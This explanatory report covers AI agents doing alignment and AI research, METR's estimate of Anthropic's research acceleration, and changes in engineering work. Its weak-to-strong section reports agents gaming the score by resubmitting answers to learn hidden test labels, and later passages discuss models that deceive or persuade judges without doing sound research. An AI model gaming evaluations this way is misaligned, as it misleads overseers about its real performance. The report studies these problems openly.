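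In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on one AI safety problem for several days. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model has to learn from them. The score for a training method is

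gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model scored 80 after training on correct labels, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine Claude agents, sharing their findings and code, recovered 97% in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The agents designed their own experiments, and several succeeded with ideas that the researchers had expected to fail.

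People still chose the problem, built the data sets and defined the score. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. Agents also did worse when more detailed guidance required them to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

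The 97% probably overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some found that they could learn the correct label for a test question by changing their answer to it and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen this or several other tricks.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new data. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding problems, but the other failed on coding. When they applied a successful method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn a clear enough signal from the model, so this one attempt doesn't prove that the idea fails at scale.

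A larger project followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten known faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. The agents could see their scores on several public tests but not the questions, and a separate evaluator kept one more test hidden. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on the hidden test.

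The team paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and never saw a result, while the agents could revise their methods after every trial. The agents' best method was also picked from about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points, the luckiest would score about eight points too high.

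According to Anthropic's summary of the project, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, and the researchers closed 20%. The researchers' figure is an average of six people's proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

In this project, 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents may have needed no new direction because earlier researchers had already published one. All 60 runs started from a survey of published research, and 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy used one published technique. This may explain why the finding seems to contradict the weak-to-strong result.

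Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the same ten faults, and the team didn't check whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning.

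Both projects measured the quality of the agents' ideas and their coding speed together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by having one model propose experiments and interpret the results while another wrote all the code. Twenty-four experts also did the first model's job, with the same coding model and the same 40 hours of computing on one GPU. On average over the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, needing less than half as much computing to reach the same score, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

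The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start.

The models also depended on having a score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the comparison is uneven because the experts could see their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 model submissions and found no truly new component in any of them. The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required one.

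### Answering an open research question

Frontier research often has no clear score for success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it started with. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to rented GPUs. The papers' original authors then graded its work.

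The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the twelve collaborators who made predictions beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own, but rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

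The main reason was that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the paper on tables, the agent tested a few possible warning signals inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". In the paper on personas, the agent had apparently hand-picked the main traits it studied, and the reviewer David Africa found its choice of experiments "bizarre". Both papers were also hard to read and added little to earlier work.

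The logs show where the research went wrong. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, tested them on small or artificial data sets and gave them up within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents rarely considered that a poor early result might come from a weak test rather than a bad idea.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their automated reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it pointed out many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

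Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Even so, the gap in grades was large, and GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when the team repeated the experiment on tables. A more serious limitation is that both AI models now have stronger successors. Also, nobody gave human researchers the same six days, so the comparison is with papers that took people months.

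### Choosing the goal

Even in that experiment, people supplied the question. Tests of whether AI systems can choose goals mostly measure agreement with human researchers, because nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have worked out.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements, and the 92 pairs tested covered only judgements they felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

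Writing proposals is harder to score. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. By its measure, the proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The proposals agreed with the papers more often on the problem than on the concrete approach. This suggests that the models could find a promising subject but had trouble turning it into a plan.

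A brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly on this test. To check for that, the team asked experts to rate proposals without knowing who had written them, and the experts gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. The result may still understate what the best systems can do, because several of the models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither test closely resembles the decision a research lead makes, which also depends on the company's chips, its staff and what its rivals are doing.

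### Can models learn research taste?

Anthropic suggests that AI systems may acquire taste as they have acquired other skills they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. The best evidence for this is how fast the scores have risen. On the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, the best models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

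Direct training seems to help as well. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to judge which research ideas would have more impact. The model also worked on papers from later years and in fields it had not seen in training.

But these gains may not extend to choosing goals. Citations partly measure fashion, and a paper can be widely cited without helping anyone build a better model. Other parts of taste are improving more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score of an experiment before anyone ran it. The best model had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit that chance places on accuracy, and on the current trend models would not close 90% of it until October 2030. The comparison with jokes also has a weakness, because people can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds.

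The opposing argument is that developers can't train taste because the feedback is too slow, too costly and too hard to score. Each 30-minute trial in the project by Chen and colleagues used about $1 of GPU time, so feedback from 100 trials would cost about $100. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run of GPT-4.5 cost $346 million. At that price, feedback on 100 recipes at full size would cost about $35 billion.

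Scoring research is also difficult, because a judge may not recognise good work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A model that learned from such judgements might get better at persuading its judges without getting better at research. AI judges don't obviously solve this. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot flawed methods in 1,099 research proposals, and Zhong and colleagues cite it as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound. The automated reviewer in the NeurIPS experiment rejected two bad papers, but it wasn't tested on a good one, so it may reject everything.

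The best reply is that a model can learn a good deal from cheaper experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that in mid-2025, leading models without special training did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that knowledge drawn from records of past experiments improved predictions about untried ones. When agents used those predictions to decide what to run, their best gain rose by 15.8%, or by 11.6% if the knowledge came from other kinds of experiment. The 2,600 records took about 171,000 GPU-hours to produce, or around $130 per experiment at $2 per GPU-hour. A large developer presumably has many more records of its own.

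People also develop research taste despite slow feedback. A pre-training team has only a few large runs a year, so its researchers must learn mostly from small experiments, reading and one another. Learning is therefore possible even when feedback is slow, although current models may need far more examples than people do.

Wen and colleagues ask whether automated research needs taste or just a wide enough variety of attempts. When each attempt costs a dollar, an agent can make 150 and keep the best, but that won't work when each one takes a large share of a company's chips.

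Models will probably continue to learn the parts of research taste that small experiments can test, such as designing an experiment or predicting its result. It is much less certain that this will help them choose which methods to scale up. Small experiments can favour the wrong method, and a model that has learned only from them may repeat the mistake with more confidence. A developer could ask its models to commit to a choice before each large run and later compare their record with its researchers'. But it takes at least 100 decisions to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing, and at a few large runs a year, collecting that many could take decades.

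## How much faster does a developer move when AI does part of the work?

Agents write most of the code at Anthropic, but people still set the goals and decide which results to trust. A company in that position speeds up by less than its coding does. Computer engineers have a formula for this called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors could speed up a computer only so far because some steps have to run one after another. The formula works for any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't:

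S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here S is the speed-up of the whole job, p is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If a project used to take 100 hours and AI makes 80 hours of that work 10 times faster, that part now takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20. The whole project takes 28 hours, so it moves about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 5.

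| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI part 10 times faster | AI part 100 times faster | AI part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

A company that works 3.6 times as fast with AI agents as without them would reach 5.3 times by handing the agents half of the remaining human work, but only 4.8 times by making them another ten times faster.

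People do more of a task when it takes less time, but Amdahl's law treats the mix of work as fixed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to one Anthropic researcher, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more of them. The law doesn't count those extra experiments or any new work that AI creates, such as checking what the agents produce.

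### The code-review bottleneck

Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Somebody normally reads each change for mistakes before it goes into the shared software. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in the years from 2021 to 2024. If an engineer used to spend four hours a week reading colleagues' code, eight times as much would take 32 hours at the same speed, so people can't be reading all of it the way they used to.

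The next table shows a hypothetical engineer's week. Each column contains the same amount of useful work, but the AI-written code takes longer to review in the last two columns.

| Hours | Before AI | Coding 10 times faster | Twice as much reviewing | Four times as much reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Everything else | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
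| Total | 40 | 22 | 26 | 34 |
| Speed-up | – | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

In the last column, reviewing takes up two-thirds of the time that faster coding saved. Anthropic now has Claude review every change as well, which adds part of the reviewing to the work that AI speeds up. But Claude missed about two-thirds of the bugs when Anthropic tested it, so engineers who relied on it alone would gain speed but lose some reliability.

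Automatic tests can't fully replace a human reviewer either. In March 2026, METR looked at code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark for repairing real software. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. At that rate, a reviewer has to read about two finished changes for each one accepted. METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback, but giving feedback also takes reviewers' time.

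### What if the chips stay the same?

AI research also needs compute for experiments, and faster workers don't bring more chips with them. Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into a process to what comes out. A common one is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

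- Y is research output, such as the number of useful findings per month.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- C is the compute available for experiments.
- a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. At 0.5, labour and compute have equal weight.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can replace the other.
- ρ (rho) is only a way of writing σ that makes the formula work. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use Y = L^a × C^(1 − a) instead.

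L, C and Y equal 1 for a company as it is today. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. If the weights are equal and labour rises tenfold while compute stays the same, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. The table gives results for other cases.

| Labour multiplied by | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
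| 900 | 2.0 | 30 | 240 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the output. The calculation is the same as Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up, except that the slow half is now limited by chips. At an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no upper limit.

In a laboratory, replacing compute with labour means thinking harder to run fewer or smaller experiments. A researcher might design a trial more carefully, look for bugs before starting it, or stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Nobody knows how far this can go. One reason may be that the three elasticities give almost the same result when labour only doubles, as the first row of the table shows, so we can learn little from a company's ordinary growth about what a hundredfold increase would do.

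Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted all research compute alike, labour and compute appeared to be good substitutes. But the two appeared to be complements when they assumed that useful experiments needed more compute each year as the leading models grew. If so, more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They often can, but a small trial can also favour the wrong method, and four companies are a very small sample for settling the question.

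### What eight times as much code implies

The same reasoning applies within one researcher's job, where coding is one input and thinking, reading and discussion are others. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, applied it to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Every standard model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output.

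When a researcher's coding becomes eight times as productive, their overall productivity rises by much less, because coding takes only part of their time. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, the overall gain is a factor of 8^a, where a is the share of time spent on coding. That factor is 2 if coding takes a third of their time and about 2.8 if it takes half.

If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, the eightfold rise in code could hardly have happened. A researcher who spent half the week coding would have at most twice as much time for other work if coding took no time, and so would need at most twice as much code. Anthropic's staff must therefore be using code in place of other kinds of work, or writing a lot of code they don't need.

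Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. Anthropic itself thinks the rise in code overstates the gain in productivity. If half of the new code were unnecessary, the useful amount would have risen fourfold, and the productivity of the researcher who spends a third of their time coding would have risen by a factor of only 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

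### What researchers expected from full automation

In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In this scenario, the companies would have 900 times as much labour, while compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate.

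The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. With equal weights, the CES function gives that range if the elasticity is between 0.5 and about 0.93. This is well below Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic estimate, though the comparison is loose because the researchers were also considering that ideas become harder to find.

Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that more labour wouldn't bring an enormous speed-up because a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They expected small experiments to gain most, since writing the code often takes most of the time. Large experiments would gain less because researchers usually remove the bugs at a smaller scale first.

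They disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One argued that many people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a system that found more of them would make a large difference. A third pointed out that AI systems could read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

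Researchers also disagreed about management. One thought companies already used their chips about as well as they could, especially for large runs. Another believed that human organisations waste a lot of effort because executives can't keep up with what everyone is doing, and that copies of one model might coordinate better.

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. It consists of five people whom the interviewers knew through their own networks, and Forethought says they are closest to researchers who expect fast progress. The five were also describing a hypothetical company, two years before agents did much of the work at a real one.

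### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best test of these ideas so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

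METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This meant the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

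The result depends a good deal on how one does the calculation.

| Estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

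The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks. Changing that assumption produces the much wider range in the second row. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the headline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations, and nobody has shown which is right. Anthropic's own index may have understated how fast its models improved in the earlier period, in which case the true acceleration is smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing it with them would understate its progress.

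METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence other than the index, and the team was not unanimous. METR had reason to be careful, because it would have thought a large acceleration unlikely. Progress normally gets harder as a field advances, so a company has to add researchers and compute just to maintain its pace.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration today, perhaps 80%. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

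If the 80% figure is right, AI made Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast at improving its models as it would otherwise have been. The rate rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so without the extra help from AI the rate would have been about 1.2. The effect would be larger compared with having no AI at all, because staff already had some help from Claude in 2024 and 2025, the baseline period.

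AI systems mostly assisted people rather than working on their own. METR reports that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, most of the acceleration came from work at about level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale, with people still directing or supervising it.

METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This seems to conflict with the accounts of the researchers who told Forethought that experiments were already waiting for chips. The rapid growth of Anthropic's compute may partly explain the difference, and a shortage can also slow progress without stopping it. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times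 as it received more detailed information.

### Why twelvefold at a desk can mean twofold for the company

Even if the Anthropic employees who reported a twelvefold gain in October's Slack polls were all right, the company could still be improving its models only twice as fast.

By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the work as a whole becomes about twice as fast. The CES function gives a similar result. If all research labour became 12 times as productive but compute stayed the same, output would rise to about 1.8 times its original level at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, it would rise to 3.5 times, which is less consistent with METR's estimate. We can't tell from these figures whether the speed-up is limited by the unchanged work, the fixed compute, or both.

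The polls also asked people to compare their work with what they could do without AI, while METR compared the company with its own past. Someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for it to run, and Brinsa points out that ten quick experiments may yield nothing worth keeping. An employee running them could still honestly feel 12 times as productive.

Anthropic's earlier claim that Mythos Preview had made its research staff about four times as productive met with a similar response. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true fourfold gain would make the whole company progress at close to twice its old rate. In the CES function with equal weights and an elasticity of 1, four times the labour gives exactly twice the output. The post's author didn't believe the fourfold figure. His best guess was that AI had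 the same effect as making everybody work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, and he expected well-informed Anthropic employees to agree with something closer to 1.5 than to 4. He had low confidence in these numbers, which concern a model that Anthropic's staff have since replaced with better ones.

### Why a factor of two matters

Anthropic cares whether the number is just above or just below 2 because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

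In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests were too easy for the latest models. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

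By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks the company has already met it.

Her reading is reasonable, but METR's baseline doesn't exactly match the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic was improving unusually slowly in 2024 and 2025, which METR considers possible, a doubling from that level might fall short of the threshold. If AI was already speeding up the research by then, the comparison understates AI's effect, because the baseline already includes part of it.

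### The missing evidence and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could still state its conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Even people who saw this material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement far more than METR would like.

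There are reasons to trust METR's findings. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did receive free use of Claude, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also disclosed facts that reflect less well on the process. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making its models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

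Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

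Both of his reasons may be sincere, but either would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one explains a particular redaction. Anthropic was also two weeks away from selling shares to the public. The commentator thezvi praised the company for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against the threshold in its policy.

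### Could it be a single jump?

A rising average doesn't prove that a company has settled into a faster pace, because a single jump can also raise it. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month. Halfway through a year, an unusually good model adds six points at once, and then the index returns to its old pace. It gains 18 points that year instead of 12, so the company seems to have moved 1.5 times as fast, but the next year the index gains only 12 again.

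Claude Mythos Preview may have been a jump of that kind. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts its lead over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, into nearly three doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from 12 hours to 87. METR's tests couldn't confirm this because they stop being reliable at about 16 hours. The analysis also considers other explanations, such as more compute. If a bigger training run produced most of the jump, it would be weak evidence of how much AI helped the researchers.

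Anthropic's unreleased models are the main evidence against this reading. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that the trend jumped once at Mythos and otherwise didn't change, but thinks the internal models rule that out. METR's data included three of these internal models, whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Brinsa agrees that they make a lasting change more plausible. But they cover only a few months, and nobody outside the company can run them.

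Other sceptics doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's models' results on real research tasks as flat. His argument came out before METR's assessment and concerns a different company, so the two don't directly conflict. But it affects how to interpret METR's figure, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and rapid improvement on those may not carry over to research problems without a clear answer. Lorica shares this reservation in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) but still considers the central finding significant.

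METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to hiring and other human causes, or by relying on tasks that are easy to score. It says the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's central estimate is far above that range, but its lower figures come close to it, so his forecast may still prove roughly right.

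### Will faster research make research faster still?

Cotra warns in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The acceleration compounds only if each better model speeds up work on the next one by more than the added difficulty slows it down.

Suppose the first of a series of equal improvements takes 12 months. Each improvement makes research 1.3 times as fast as before, but the next one needs 1.5 times as much research. The second then takes almost 14 months and the third about 16, so progress slows even though AI is helping more every year. If each improvement doubled the speed of research instead, the second would take nine months and the third less than seven.

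The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a fuller model of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note that METR published in July 2026. They mainly ask whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, which again depends partly on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, labour can at most double research output, however good the models become, and the feedback runs out. If it is 1 or higher, the feedback can continue for as long as better models add enough labour to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

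METR's assessment is consistent with both cases. A doubling could come from an elasticity of 0.5, at the very top of its range, or from an elasticity of 1 with a much smaller gain in labour than the Slack polls suggest. After another large improvement in the models, output would barely rise in the first case but would keep climbing in the second.

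## How are the jobs inside AI companies changing, and what is expected next?

AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, so it also changes their work. Anthropic recalls that in its early years, staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any technology company. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. Engineers type less code and spend more time describing what the work should achieve, directing several agents and reading their output.

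Some people find this unsettling. One employee wrote that on days when everything works, nothing they do seems to matter, and that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic chose this remark from internal discussions, so it doesn't show how many people feel that way, but a staff survey gives a better idea.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions from February and August of that year. The first two rows of the table are the staff's own estimates, and the others come from the session records.

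| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of daily work in which staff used Claude | 28% (a year before) | 59% |
| Gain in productivity from Claude | 20% (a year before) | 50% |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per session | 9.8 (February) | 21.2 |
| Messages from the person, average per session | 6.2 (February) | 4.1 |
| Sessions that involved designing or planning code | 1.0% (February) | 9.9% |

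The staff used Claude for most of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They may have understood that phrase in different ways. They gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, unimportant or boring. They handled strategy themselves, as well as design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the company. Some spent more time on a task with Claude than without it, often because they had to clean up its code.

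Many people could now work outside their own speciality. An engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface, which surprised the company's designers. Researchers made their own interactive charts. One person said that building something, arranging meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but now took a couple of hours with colleagues in the room.

The same people worried about losing practice. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns how the system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the person learns less. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because checking Claude's work takes the same coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. A security engineer needed experience to see the danger in one of Claude's proposals, which the engineer described as "really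 smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest.

Others were less concerned. One engineer admitted to getting rusty but expected the skills to come back if needed, and another sometimes solved problems without Claude to stay sharp. The study recorded engineers' worries about losing skills but didn't test whether their skills had declined.

Claude has also replaced some conversations between colleagues. One employee sent it 80–90% of their questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed said they worked with their teams as much as before. OpenAI's office hours were also emptier in 2026, so the change is less likely to be unique to one company. The harm may take years to appear, because today's junior engineers would be reviewing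 agents' hardest work in five years.

The study has several weaknesses. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply. The researchers contacted 207 people directly, of whom 64 responded, and another 68 people answered a general appeal on Slack. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the delegation figure is almost certainly out of date. The worries about practice and mentoring are probably more relevant now, because people delegate more work.

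### Does expertise still help?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. With that many users, most must work outside AI companies. A Claude model read each session, listed the important decisions and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

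The model also rated how much the person seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. People can rate as experts without being programmers. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong. Success counts as "verified" in the table only if there is firm evidence, such as passing tests.

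| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

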